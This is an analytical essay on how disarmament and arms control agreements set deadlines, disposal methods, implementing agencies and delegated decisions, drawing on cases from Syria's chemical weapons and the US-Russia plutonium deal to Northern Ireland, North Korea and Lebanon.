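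The United States got around the lack of a host by installing two mobile neutralization units on a cargo ship, the *Cape Ray*. The crew neutralized about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous chemicals in the Mediterranean. They could not dump the liquid waste at sea, so plants in Finland and Germany treated it. Commercial plants in Britain, Finland and the United States destroyed other chemicals.

Syria shipped out its last declared chemicals on 23 June 2014, more than four months late. The *Cape Ray* finished its work in August, and a company in Texas destroyed the last of the declared stockpile in January 2016. Every deadline for removal and destruction slipped, yet the whole job took less than two and a half years. The United States took 33 years to destroy its own declared stockpile, from the first burning on Johnston Atoll in 1990 to the last rocket at Blue Grass in 2023.

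This speed was possible because the threat of force gave Syria a reason to cooperate and other governments supplied the ships, plants and money. Most of the chemicals were also liquids in bulk containers, which are far easier to neutralize than Kentucky's rockets. Another country that accepted a deadline before choosing a method could not count on the same help.

The programme also covered only what Syria had declared. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. After that government fell, the OPCW said in 2025 that it had more than 100 suspected sites to examine. A more exact disposal clause would not have revealed these sites, just as it would not have revealed the FMLN's hidden arms caches.

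### Plutonium: one method, and permission to change it

Plutonium is an element, so burning it or treating it with chemicals doesn't destroy it. Engineers can use it as reactor fuel, which splits some of it and leaves the rest in dangerously radioactive spent fuel. They can also mix it with other material and bury it.

In 2000 Russia and the United States each agreed to dispose of at least 34 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium. The original text, which the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) has put online, allowed two main methods. The parties could make the plutonium into mixed oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium, and use it in reactors, or they could immobilize it by sealing it in glass or ceramic and surrounding it with highly radioactive waste. According to Russia Matters, a Harvard project, MOX cost more and was potentially less secure, but Russian experts insisted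 that plutonium was valuable fuel, not waste.

The two governments dropped immobilization when they amended the agreement in 2010. According to the US State Department's *2000 Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement as amended by the 2010 Protocol* (2010), both declared reactor use as the method for all their plutonium and could use another method only if both agreed in writing. The United States aimed to open a MOX plant in South Carolina in 2016, and both countries planned to start disposing of plutonium in 2018. They had to reach a rate of at least 1.3 tonnes a year. At that minimum rate, disposing of 34 tonnes would take 26 years.

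By 2016 the American plant was far behind schedule. Tabirian (2016), in *U.S.-Russian Plutonium Disposition Deal Collapses Under Weight of MOX Battle*, reported that the Department of Energy expected construction to cost $17 billion and last until 2048, while the contractor expected it to cost about $10 billion and finish in 2029. The department put the cost of the whole programme at $50 billion to $60 billion. The Obama administration wanted to dilute the plutonium and bury it in New Mexico instead, but South Carolina's members of Congress fought to keep the plant.

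The United States needed Russia's written consent to change its disposal method. Tabirian suggests that either country could change its method with 90 days' notice, but that clause covers a change of facilities. Russian officials objected that the United States might later dig up the buried plutonium. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists called this "a lot of baloney", because the burial site will eventually cave in and other countries would notice any attempt to dig there.

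The agreement's test for when plutonium counted as disposed of could not settle this argument, because the negotiators had written it for spent fuel. Among other things, each fuel assembly had to be radioactive enough after 30 years to give anyone a metre away at least one sievert an hour, which would be fatal within several hours. Diluted plutonium gives off little penetrating radiation, so it would fail the test however deeply the United States buried it.

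In April 2016 President Putin complained that Russia had built its facilities and the United States had not, according to IPFM's *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (2016). He suspended the agreement in October. The reasons in his decree included "unfriendly actions" by the United States and its inability to dispose of its plutonium, according to IPFM's *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016).

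The dispute over method may have been more an excuse for Russia to suspend the agreement than the cause. To resume it, Russia demanded fewer American forces in the newer NATO countries, an end to sanctions and compensation for the damage the sanctions had done, none of which concerned plutonium. Lyman told Tabirian that Russia was retaliating for the collapse of talks on Syria and the general decline in relations. Still, because the agreement fixed the method, the United States was in the wrong, and Russia could leave without looking like the side that had broken its word.

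On 27 October 2025, Putin signed a law ending Russia's participation in the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement. IPFM's *Russia withdraws from the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) argues that the agreement had never been in force, because Russia did not officially publish its 2011 ratification law. But the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Russia formally withdraws from the Protocol for the elimination of military plutonium* says it took effect in July 2011. The difference may matter little, since the two governments had agreed to apply the agreement provisionally from when they signed it.

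Putin's 2016 decree also banned military use of the 34 tonnes, and IPFM concludes that this ban still seems to apply. The United States cancelled the South Carolina plant in 2018. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Energy to stop most of the dilution programme and offer surplus plutonium to industry as reactor fuel, which is close to what Russia had wanted from the start.

### Fixing the result or fixing the technique

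Negotiators can specify the condition in which weapons must end up, or they can specify how to get them there. The IRA fixed only a result when it promised to put its weapons "beyond use". The five cases combine the two in different ways:

| Case | Required end state | Technique | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal | Left largely to later talks | Storage fixed in detail | Storage held, and the army took the weapons after five years |
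| INF Treaty | Fixed for each item | A short list of options, with a free choice of equipment | Finished three weeks early |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Fixed | Free, apart from three banned methods | Declared American and Russian stocks destroyed, years late |
| Syria | Fixed | Open at first | Declared stock destroyed, about 18 months late |
| Plutonium agreement | Defined in terms of spent fuel | Fixed, unless both sides agreed to a change | Neither side disposed of any plutonium under it |

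Under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the plutonium agreement, the United States looked for another disposal method after its first ran into trouble at home. Under the convention it could switch on its own, and it eventually finished destroying its weapons. Under the plutonium agreement it needed Russia's consent, and it asked when relations were at their worst in decades. The same consent rule had not stopped Russia from changing the type of reactor it would use in 2010, when relations were better. A fixed technique therefore seems most dangerous in a long programme, because nobody can know how the parties will get along when one of them needs a change.

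The INF Treaty shows that specifying techniques in detail can also work. Its negotiators chose cutting, crushing and burning, which both countries already knew how to do. The plutonium negotiators relied on an American plant that did not exist yet. An agreement should probably specify a technique only when each side could start using it soon after signing.

Nepal fits the distinction least well. The parties specified exactly how the weapons would be stored but postponed deciding what would finally happen to them, and the arrangement still held. They needed only to keep the weapons out of use during an election and the talks that followed, and the lock, camera and alarm were enough for that. The same system would have been a poor choice for nerve gas, which becomes more dangerous to store as its containers age.

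Specifying the result helps only if the parties can recognize it without referring to a particular technique. Under the INF protocol, they could measure a severed chassis. It is harder to judge whether the disposal of plutonium is irreversible, as it would be for AI chips that an owner had disabled but not shredded. The United States and Russia could have agreed that plutonium must be at least as hard to recover as it is from spent fuel, whatever the disposal method. They would then have had to decide whether burial in New Mexico met that standard. The agreement gave such questions to a joint commission that could act only by consensus, so either government could have blocked a decision.

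## Who must be named to carry it out, and with what powers?

Naming a body is of little use unless the parties also agree on its powers, who will staff and pay for it, and when it starts work. Those powers vary. Either government could block the joint commission on plutonium, whereas the head of the monitoring mission in Aceh could overrule both parties.

### Five jobs an agreement can assign

Somebody has to collect the weapons, verify the count, settle disputes, pay the fighters and report on progress. One body can do several of these jobs, but each job needs its own instructions.

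| Job | Tasks and access | Staff and money | Start | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Which items to accept, at which sites, and whether staff may search for more | Enough people, beds and storage for the busiest day | Before the first handover | Who can reject a weapon or turn a person away |
| Verifying | What to inspect, with entry to sites and records | Technical experts, on a budget that neither party can cut | Before collection | Whether a finding needs the parties' consent |
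| Settling disputes | Which questions the body can rule on | A small panel | On signature | Majority vote, neutral chair or named arbiter, and whether rulings bind |
| Paying | Who qualifies, for how much, and when | Cash in hand and a register of names | The day collection opens | Who decides on eligibility and appeals |
| Reporting | Which figures to publish, and for whom | A small secretariat | A fixed date, then regular intervals | Whether a party can block a report |

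Giving the first two jobs to one body saves money, but then nobody checks the collector's count.

PILPG's *Peace Agreement Draft Language Guide* gives negotiators model clauses for monitoring bodies. The parties fill in who sits on the body, how many days it has to deploy and whether it reports weekly or monthly. They also promise its staff freedom of movement and access to facilities. For a commission on which both parties sit, PILPG suggests a neutral chair and notes that outsiders in this position often break ties. The guide has no clause on the body's budget.

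If the body is a UN mission, the parties can't settle its budget. As Zawels (1996) describes in *Specificity in Peacekeeping Operation Mandates*, the Security Council adopts the mandate, the General Assembly approves the money in a separate vote, and the UN Secretariat looks for governments willing to send troops. The Secretariat usually sounds out governments beforehand, but a mission can still have few soldiers for months after the Council creates it. A peace agreement that promises the UN will collect weapons on a given date therefore depends on people who did not sign it.

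### Vague tasks and too few people

In 2003 Small Arms Survey found that the disarmament tasks in peace missions' mandates were often too vague, and the resources too limited, for missions to carry them out. Even so, the mandates had become more specific since 1989.

The surveyed texts vary widely in how specific they are. In 1997 the Security Council told its observers in Tajikistan to monitor the disarmament of opposition fighters, but the clause includes no method for doing so. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2000, the Council set a 45-day deadline, but only for writing an action plan. Bosnia's 1995 peace agreement was much clearer about powers. It allowed NATO-led troops to compel the removal of weapons from any location if they judged the weapons a threat.

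Small Arms Survey attributes much of the vagueness to political compromise. Governments that disagree about whether peacekeepers should confiscate weapons can all vote for wording such as "assist". A closer-knit organization such as NATO may find it easier to agree on clear orders.

A mandate with strong powers is dangerous without consent and enough soldiers. The second UN mission in Somalia was the first UN mission with authority to disarm people by force. Some Somali factions came to see it as a threat, and gunmen killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers in 1993. The UN later concluded that its peacekeepers were not suited to forcible disarmament in hostile places. In eastern Croatia, a better-equipped UN mission bought weapons that civilians handed in voluntarily, and warned that it would confiscate any illegal ones it found later.

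A mandate can also be clear but impossible to carry out, because naming a competent agency does not give armed groups a reason to disarm. Rusch describes how disarmament clauses pass from peace agreements into Security Council mandates even in countries such as the Central African Republic, where armed groups control large territories and the state is too weak to replace them.

*Examining the Security Council's Use of Conventional Arms Control* (Gill, 2026), a study for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, draws on Council debates and interviews with officials. Gill found that Council members often praise arms control measures but complain that the bodies responsible for them lack the skills and resources. In 2021 India, China and Russia abstained on a resolution about using peacekeepers to help monitor arms embargoes. India objected that the extra work would spread peacekeepers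 too thinly and that missions would suffer without extra resources for it.

Gill did not grade the wording of disarmament mandates, so the study can't show whether they are still as vague as they were in 2003. Arms embargoes, a related tool, have become more exact about which items they cover, who monitors them and when they end. But the people who enforce them have not always known the rules. In 2024 the Council noted that gangs in Haiti were still getting weapons, partly because the institutions responsible for enforcing the embargo did not know its provisions. The following year the Council authorized a new force to help the Haitian police and army seize, record and dispose of illegal arms.

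Gill recommends that the Council give missions enough resources for the arms control tasks it assigns them. Small Arms Survey made much the same point 23 years earlier.

### Macedonia: a small task with a number and an end date

Ethnic Albanian rebels of the National Liberation Army (NLA) fought government forces in Macedonia for about six months in 2001. In June, the president asked NATO to help disarm them. The Arms Control Association's *NATO Collects Weapons in Macedonia* (2001) reports that NATO set four conditions for deploying: a ceasefire, a political agreement among the main parties, a disarmament plan that the rebels accepted, and an understanding on how its troops would work.

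The political agreement came on 13 August. NATO was to collect 3,300 weapons in 30 days, including more than 2,950 assault rifles. It would accept weapons that rebels brought in voluntarily but would not search for others. Parliament promised to start work on rights for ethnic Albanians once NATO had collected a third of the weapons.

Collection began on 27 August, and NATO had collected a third of its target by 30 August. It finished on schedule on 26 September with 3,875 weapons, 17% more than the target, according to Arms Control Association's *NATO Ends Weapons Collection in Macedonia* (2001). A separate mission of about 1,000 troops took over the next day to protect international monitors, according to NATO's *Peace support operations in North Macedonia (2001-2003)*. NATO did not extend the collection mandate to cover this task.

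The weapons target made it easy to check whether NATO had done its job, but it was a weak measure of disarmament. NATO derived it from an estimate of 2,000 rebel fighters. During the war, the Macedonian armed forces had suspected that the rebels held 6,000 to 8,000 small arms. Once the target became public, politicians began to claim that the rebels had far more. The prime minister called the figure "ridiculous and humiliating", and PBS (2001) reported that he put the arsenal closer to 60,000.

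His estimate may have been political, but NATO sources later gave Small Arms Survey some reason to doubt the target too. They reportedly said in 2002 that the collected weapons were about a tenth of the NLA's arsenal, which would imply a total of nearly 39,000 weapons. Western military observers thought that 50% to 70% of the collected weapons worked. Nobody registered the fighters, so the size of the NLA remains unclear.

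The Peace Accords Matrix rates disarmament in Macedonia as fully implemented. That is fair by the agreement's terms, since the rebels handed over what they had promised, and the country returned to an uneasy peace. The narrow mandate was useful mainly for starting a political exchange. NATO could finish on time because it had not agreed to find every gun, or to pay and retrain the people who gave them up.

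### Liberia: a named mission that was not ready

Liberia's government and two rebel movements signed a peace agreement in August 2003, after Charles Taylor went into exile. The Security Council then created the UN Mission in Liberia (UNMIL) and told it to collect and destroy weapons as part of a voluntary programme, so the responsible agency counts as fixed on the scale for comparing texts. The Council also asked for an action plan, preferably within 30 days.

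UNMIL opened its first camp on 7 December at Schieffelin, outside the capital. IRIN's *Liberia* (2003) reported that the UN envoy, Jacques Klein, wanted to start quickly because he feared that hungry, idle fighters would drift away from their commanders and become uncontrollable. His fear was reasonable, but the mission did not have the staff or space for those who came.

| | Planned or expected | What happened |
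|---|---|---|
| People in the whole programme | 40,000 to 50,000 | 103,000 to 107,000 |
| Capacity of the first camp | 1,000 at a time | More than 8,000 arrivals by 14 December |
| Camps | Up to ten | One open in the first week |
| UN troops | 15,000 | Well under half had arrived by mid-December |

IRIN gives the lower planning figure. Agence France-Presse's *UN Hopes Disarmament Campaign Will Light* (2003) gives the higher one, putting the programme's cost at 50 million dollars. Peace Accords Matrix gives the final range.

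More than 2,000 former government soldiers came on the first day, according to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. Many wanted cash as soon as they handed in a gun, but UNMIL, the UN mission, had planned to pay them later. They rioted in the capital, and StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, reported at least nine deaths in three days. The Inquirer's *8,000 Combatants Disarm To UN In Liberia* (2003) covered a briefing in which an UNMIL commander blamed misinformation among the fighters. UNMIL changed its rules and paid 75 dollars at the handover, half of the first instalment.

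In mid-December the mission announced a pause in disarmament until late January, when it hoped to have more troops, IRIN reported. Disarmament did not resume until April 2004. The first phase had brought in 12,664 people and 8,686 weapons, according to Peace Accords Matrix.

The rules on who qualified caused the larger problem. A man could join the programme with a working weapon or 150 rounds of ammunition, while women and children attached to an armed group needed neither. These rules admitted people a strict "one man, one gun" test would have excluded. They also let a commander divide a stock of ammunition among relatives and friends who had never fought, each of whom could claim 300 dollars. The UN collected about 28,000 weapons, roughly one for every four people who joined.

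Together, the two errors could have added many months to the process. If each group of 1,000 stayed in a camp for one week, UNMIL could have processed 40,000 people in four weeks with ten camps open, but 105,000 would have taken more than ten weeks. With only one camp, even the 40,000 would have taken 40 weeks.

UNMIL could have made the opening date depend on its own readiness, as NATO did with its four conditions. For instance, it could have waited until it had three working camps, a set number of troops and a payment rule that commanders had explained to their fighters. Klein would have had to risk leaving those fighters armed for longer, but the long pause after the riots created that risk anyway.

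Despite the bad start, Liberia held elections in 2005 and has not returned to civil war. The mission there also had a much harder job than NATO had in Macedonia, so drafting alone can't explain the difference between the two operations.

### The Biological Weapons Convention: a deadline and nobody to check it

Governments that sign arms control treaties usually collect and destroy their own weapons. They need others mainly to check compliance, help settle disputes and handle reports. Two treaties without a standing inspectorate show how much the results can differ.

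The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in March 1975. Members had nine months to destroy their biological weapons or convert them to peaceful use. The negotiators created no agency to verify this and did not require states to declare what they had. A member that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States had renounced its biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stockpile before the convention took effect. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people and was partly hidden behind a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, under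 President Boris Yeltsin.

Visits could have exposed more, and sooner. After a Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989, American and British experts toured four of the laboratories in January 1991. They left convinced that the work was military, although their hosts denied it. From 1995 members negotiated a protocol to create inspections, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and put commercial and defence secrets at risk.

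This objection has some force because the convention bans biological agents according to their purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and its equipment can look much like a weapons maker's, so checking compliance is far harder than counting rifles or missiles.

### The Mine Ban Treaty: reports, extensions and exits

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, gives each member four years to destroy its stockpile and ten years to clear its minefields. Each member must report on both within 180 days of joining, then every year. Members can vote to send a fact-finding mission to a state they suspect of cheating, but they have never done so.

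By their own count, members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but no treaty body counts the mines independently. Belarus, Greece and Turkey missed their deadlines in 2008, and Ukraine missed its own in 2010. Turkey finished in 2011 and Belarus in 2017, while Greece and Ukraine still had mines to destroy in 2024. Because every government had declared a total, the others could tell who was late and by how much.

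The negotiators allowed no extra time for destroying stockpiles, but they did for clearance, which is slower and less predictable. A state can ask for up to ten more years if it explains the delay and presents a plan, and the other members decide by majority vote. Dozens of states have requested extensions. The procedure keeps late states inside the treaty and accountable, but it may also make lateness seem normal. MAG, a charity that clears mines, reports in *2025 landmine monitor out now* (2025) that only five countries have finished clearing their land since 2014.

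Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). A withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the state is then at war. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reported that the three Baltic states had left by the end of December and that Finland and Poland were due to follow in early 2026. The five withdrawals would reduce the treaty's membership from 166 to 161.

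All five cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Finland and Poland had each met their obligation to destroy their mines, about a million each, before deciding to withdraw from the treaty. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it would suspend its obligations until the war ends, a step Human Rights Watch considers unlawful.

An inspectorate would have done little to prevent these exits, because the five states gave notice and left openly. The notice period did give other governments six months to object and prepare.

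### Is a named agency necessary?

The Mine Ban Treaty shows that governments can destroy large stockpiles without inspectors, but how much its reporting rules contributed is less clear. China, Russia and the United States never joined, so most of the governments that did had probably already decided to give up their mines. The Soviet Union, which joined the Biological Weapons Convention while intending to keep its weapons, would presumably have filed false reports if the convention had required any.

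Landmines are also harder to use in secret. A government can hide a warehouse of mines, but once the mines are laid, they injure people whom doctors and journalists can find. Campaigners took on much of the monitoring. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a network active in more than 100 countries. Its researchers compare governments' reports with other evidence every year, although the treaty does not assign them that job. Biological weapons produce no such evidence until somebody uses them or has an accident.

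An agency with a right of entry therefore matters most when a party can gain by cheating in secret and outsiders would not notice. The Soviet programme met both conditions. However, it is uncertain what an inspectorate would have achieved in 1975, because the Soviet Union had long resisted inspections on its territory and might have refused to sign. A refusal would at least have warned other governments not to rely on its promise.

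Inspectors also need time and strong powers. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave UN inspectors in Iraq unusually wide access to sites and records. They still needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had produced biological weapons. Even the chemical weapons inspectorate, with a large staff and legal rights of access, did not find everything Syria had kept back.

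## Which details can be settled after signature?

Parties who can't agree on a date, a disposal method or an inspector can still sign and leave the matter for later. They can delegate the decision by naming who will make it, by what procedure and by when, and what applies if that fails. Or they can merely defer it, but then they have to reach another agreement themselves and have nothing to fall back on if they don't.

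If an agreement says only that the parties "will agree a timetable" for handing over weapons, a party that rejects every proposed timetable never has to hand over anything. If the agreement instead requires a commission to set the timetable within 30 days, and makes a quarter of the weapons due each month if the commission misses that date, there will be a timetable whether or not that party wants one. The party can still disobey, but it can't claim that nothing is due.

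Few real agreements delegate as fully as that. Many name a body and a procedure but no fallback.

### Northern Ireland: a target date without a method

The conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people over three decades. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) fought to end British rule, and loyalist armed groups fought to preserve it. On 10 April 1998 the British and Irish governments and most of the main political parties reached the Good Friday Agreement, under which former enemies would share power.

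The British and Irish governments had already created a body to deal with the weapons. They signed the *Agreement on Independent International Commission on Decommissioning* (1997) more than seven months before the peace deal, following a recommendation from an international panel. A Canadian general, John de Chastelain, chaired the commission.

In the disarmament clause of the British-Irish Council's *Agreement reached in the Multi-Party negotiations*, the parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to get every paramilitary group to give up its weapons within two years of the referendums on the deal. The commission would monitor, review and verify progress. The method would come from schemes that the two governments were still developing and were due to bring into force by the end of June. On the scale for comparing texts, the agreement fixes timing and agency but leaves disposal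 open. The obligation is weak, though, because the IRA did not sign and Sinn Féin, its allied party, promised only to use its influence.

Under a negotiating draft of the Good Friday Agreement, decommissioning would begin "as soon as the agreement comes into force", though the number of years allowed for it was left blank. The draft is in the archive of the Quill Project, which studies how negotiators write constitutions and treaties. The final clause includes the number of years but no start date for decommissioning. On the day of the deal, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, gave the main unionist party a letter stating his view that decommissioning should begin straight away. Sinn Féin had not agreed to the letter.

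Voters approved the deal on 22 May 1998, which is why Peace Accords Matrix gives May 2000 as the deadline. The IRA had announced on 30 April that it would not decommission, but the governments' schemes still came into force on time. These let an armed group hand weapons to the commission, leave them for collection, disclose where they were, or destroy them itself. One small loyalist group gave up some weapons that December, but the IRA gave up none.

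The negotiators had not specified what would happen if a date was missed, so politicians improvised. Unionists refused to sit in government with Sinn Féin until the IRA disarmed. They relented in December 1999, but Britain suspended the new government ten weeks later because the IRA had not started disarming.

On 6 May 2000 the IRA offered to put its arms "completely and verifiably" beyond use, and to let outsiders inspect some of its arms dumps in the meantime. The inspectors were Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa and Martti Ahtisaari, who mediated in Aceh five years later. The two governments moved the target date to June 2001 and restored the power-sharing government.

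The IRA's wording matched the commission's task, which PA-X describes as putting paramilitary arms "beyond use". The phrase would have been dangerously vague if the IRA could decide what it meant, but the commission had to be satisfied. The IRA and the commission agreed on a method in August 2001 and kept it secret. The IRA first decommissioned arms that October and did so twice more in 2002 and 2003. On 26 September 2005, de Chastelain reported that the IRA had disposed of all its arms, five years and four months after the original target. The main loyalist groups followed in 2009 and 2010.

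Secrecy about IRA disarmament undermined two political deals. In October 2003 de Chastelain could not describe the disarmament he had just watched, and the main unionist party called off the next step in a deal to restore the power-sharing government. A later deal collapsed in December 2004, partly because unionists wanted photographs and the IRA refused. Two clergymen witnessed the final stage instead. Monitors in Aceh avoided this problem by destroying weapons in public.

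When the IRA became willing to disarm, there was already a commission with legal powers, an amnesty for people who handed in weapons, and seven years of private contact with IRA representatives, so nobody had to reopen the 1998 agreement. The commission did not create that willingness. The first act of disarmament came six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Americans had much less tolerance for armed groups. The last followed a bank robbery that police blamed on the IRA and a murder by some of its members, which reduced sympathy for it among its own supporters.

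### The nuclear ban treaty: members choose the date

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in July 2017, forbids its members to have nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join, but it must take its weapons off operational status immediately and destroy them "as soon as possible but not later than a deadline" that members would set at their first meeting. It also has 60 days to submit a plan for eliminating its weapons programme.

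This is close to full delegation. The negotiators left the deadline for destroying weapons to the treaty's members, who had to meet within a year of its entry into force. If the members had not set a deadline, a nuclear-armed member would still have had to destroy its weapons as soon as possible.

The negotiators had good reason to wait. They had only a few weeks of formal talks, and no nuclear-armed state took part, so no negotiator could speak for a government that would have to dismantle its weapons.

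The pandemic delayed the first meeting by about five months, to June 2022. The members set a ten-year deadline for destroying nuclear weapons, with a possible extension of up to five years, and gave states that host another country's nuclear weapons 90 days to have them removed. Agreement was easy partly because the decision required nothing of the members. None of the more than 70 states in the treaty has nuclear weapons, so the ten-year deadline has never applied to any of them.

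The members have found it harder to name an inspector. The treaty requires them to designate a "competent international authority" to negotiate and verify the elimination of each arsenal. By their third meeting, in March 2025, they had a working group on the subject but had not designated an authority. If a nuclear-armed government joined now, its ten-year deadline would apply before anyone had been appointed to verify that it was disarming.

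### Nuclear inspections: a promise to negotiate with an agency

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting rules that show whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The treaty gives almost no detail on how safeguards work, and each of these states must accept them "as set forth in an agreement to be negotiated and concluded" with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards prevent new arsenals and do not dispose of existing ones, but they are probably the largest example in arms control of details left to later agreements.

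The NPT's negotiators limited how long a state could take to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A state that joins the treaty today must start talks by the day it joins and have its agreement in force within 18 months. The negotiators also chose an agency that had existed since 1957 and already had inspectors. After the NPT took effect in 1970, an IAEA committee wrote a standard agreement in about a year, so governments negotiated from the same text. Further documents set out the arrangements for each reactor or plant. All but a handful of the NPT's non-nuclear members now have a safeguards agreement in force.

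Delegation also let governments correct a mistake without amending the NPT, which would have required approval from a majority of its members, including every recognized nuclear power. The standard agreement led inspectors to concentrate on material and sites that a state had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium for a bomb at undeclared sites, some close to buildings they had inspected regularly. The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access. But the protocol is voluntary, so the states that worry inspectors most can decline it.

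The NPT provides no fallback if a state fails to conclude its safeguards agreement. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, so its agreement was due by June 1987. The IAEA lost some of that time by sending the wrong standard text. North Korea then objected to American nuclear weapons in South Korea, and the agreement did not take effect until April 1992. Inspectors needed the agreement to check North Korea's plutonium, and within months of its taking effect they found evidence that the country had made more than it had declared.

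### North Korea: "at an early date" and "work toward"

North Korea left the NPT in 2003. On 19 September 2005, after talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, it joined them in issuing a statement in which it committed itself to "abandoning all nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs" and to returning "at an early date" to the NPT and IAEA safeguards. The six countries set no deadline and specified no disposal method. They also left the responsible agency open, since they mentioned the IAEA but gave it no task in dismantling the weapons.

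In their joint statement of September 2005, the six countries negotiating over North Korea's nuclear program agreed to proceed "commitment for commitment, action for action", but did not list any actions. They also agreed to discuss giving North Korea a civilian reactor "at an appropriate time". The United States took that to mean after North Korea had disarmed. The day after the statement, North Korea announced that it would not give up its weapons until it had the reactor. Meanwhile the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and North Korea soon lost access to about $25 million held there. In October 2006 North Korea tested its first nuclear device.

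The same six governments then set much more exact terms. In February 2007 they agreed that North Korea would shut down its plutonium complex at Yongbyon within 60 days, under IAEA supervision, in return for 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil. It did so in July, three months late, after recovering the money from Macau. In October they agreed that North Korea would disable three plants at Yongbyon and declare its nuclear programmes by the end of the year. American experts worked on site, and by mid-2008 most of the disabling steps were complete. North Korea delivered its declaration six months late and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras.

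The six countries had still not agreed how to verify the declaration. The United States believed it had a spoken promise that inspectors could take samples, but North Korea refused to put this in writing, and the talks broke down in December 2008. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009 and tested another nuclear device in May.

The Singapore statement, signed by President Trump and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un in June 2018, was vaguer than either. North Korea promised to "work toward complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula", but the statement set no timetable, disposal method or responsible agency. American officials took the phrase to mean eliminating North Korea's weapons, whereas North Korea later said it included removing the American nuclear threat. The only procedure in the statement was a promise of further talks. North Korea wrote its status as a nuclear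 power into law in 2022 and into its constitution in 2023.

### Lebanon: an exact deadline, then 35 years of open ones

Lebanon's Taif Agreement of 1989, which ended a 15-year civil war, is an exception to the pattern of vague promises that failed. It required all militias to disband and deliver their weapons to the state within six months of a set of political steps, such as electing a president and forming a government. This fixed the timing and disposal method but left the responsible agency open, since the state would receive the weapons but nobody would check that it had them all.

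Most Lebanese militias gave up their heavy weapons in 1991. Hezbollah, a Shia movement backed by Iran, kept its arsenal with the consent of Syria, whose army dominated Lebanon. Hezbollah's supporters argued that it was a resistance movement against Israel's occupation of the south, not a militia, a term the Taif negotiators had not defined. Libnanews' *Accord de Taëf* points out that the agreement neither mentioned Hezbollah nor exempted it, and that it dealt with the Israeli occupation in a separate chapter without explicitly making disarmament depend on it.

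Israel left southern Lebanon in 2000, and Hezbollah kept its weapons. After the two fought a war in 2006, the UN Security Council repeated that all armed groups in Lebanon must disarm but set no deadline.

The next war ended in a ceasefire in November 2024. Israel would withdraw within 60 days, and the Lebanese army would "confiscate all unauthorized arms", starting south of the Litani river. An American-led committee would monitor both sides. The ceasefire set a deadline for the Israeli withdrawal but none for disarming Hezbollah across the country, and it did not specify what would happen to confiscated weapons. Israel and Lebanon extended the withdrawal deadline to 18 February 2025, and Israel then kept troops at five positions.

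In August 2025 the Lebanese cabinet told the army to plan for a state monopoly on weapons by the end of the year. The cabinet welcomed the army's plan a month later but published no full timetable. According to Eurasia Review's *A Little Headroom In Lebanon*, the army announced in January 2026 that it had substantially completed the first phase, south of the Litani, although it could not reach some sites. Hezbollah still operated as an independent force elsewhere.

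#### The 2026 framework

In March 2026, two days after a war with Iran began, Hezbollah fired at Israel and large-scale fighting resumed. Naharnet's *Lebanon's deal with Israel requires Hezbollah to disarm. That might be difficult* (2026) reported that Israeli strikes had killed more than 4,000 people in Lebanon by late June. On 26 June, Israel and Lebanon signed a framework in Washington that tied Israel's withdrawal to Hezbollah's disarmament. Hezbollah was not a party to it, and its leader, Naim Qassem, promised to keep fighting until Israel left.

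Some details may not be public. i24NEWS's *Israel-Lebanon security revealed* (2026) describes a confidential annex on the steps of disarmament and withdrawal. Naharnet's *Aoun reportedly presents Trump with plan to disarm Hezbollah, strengthen army* (2026) reports that Lebanon's president, Joseph Aoun, took his own plan for carrying out the framework to Washington in July.

The two governments had not settled who would verify disarmament. Nearly seven weeks after the signing, *UK, Italy among states considered to verify Hezbollah disarmament, sources say* (Cornwell and Gebeily, 2026) reported a shortlist of Britain, Italy, Switzerland and Indonesia. The plan was to begin with pilot zones that Israel would leave and the Lebanese army would control alone. A Washington Institute assessment of 15 November, cited by Eurasia Review, found that no initial zone had formal certification and that the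 sides had no verifier they could both accept. On 2 December, *Beyond military deployment* (Shehadeh, 2026) relayed an Israeli newspaper's report that Israel now wanted private security companies to oversee the zones.

Without a verifier, nobody can certify that a zone has been disarmed, so Israel can treat every zone as still armed. Lebanon cannot solve this on its own by disarming Hezbollah faster.

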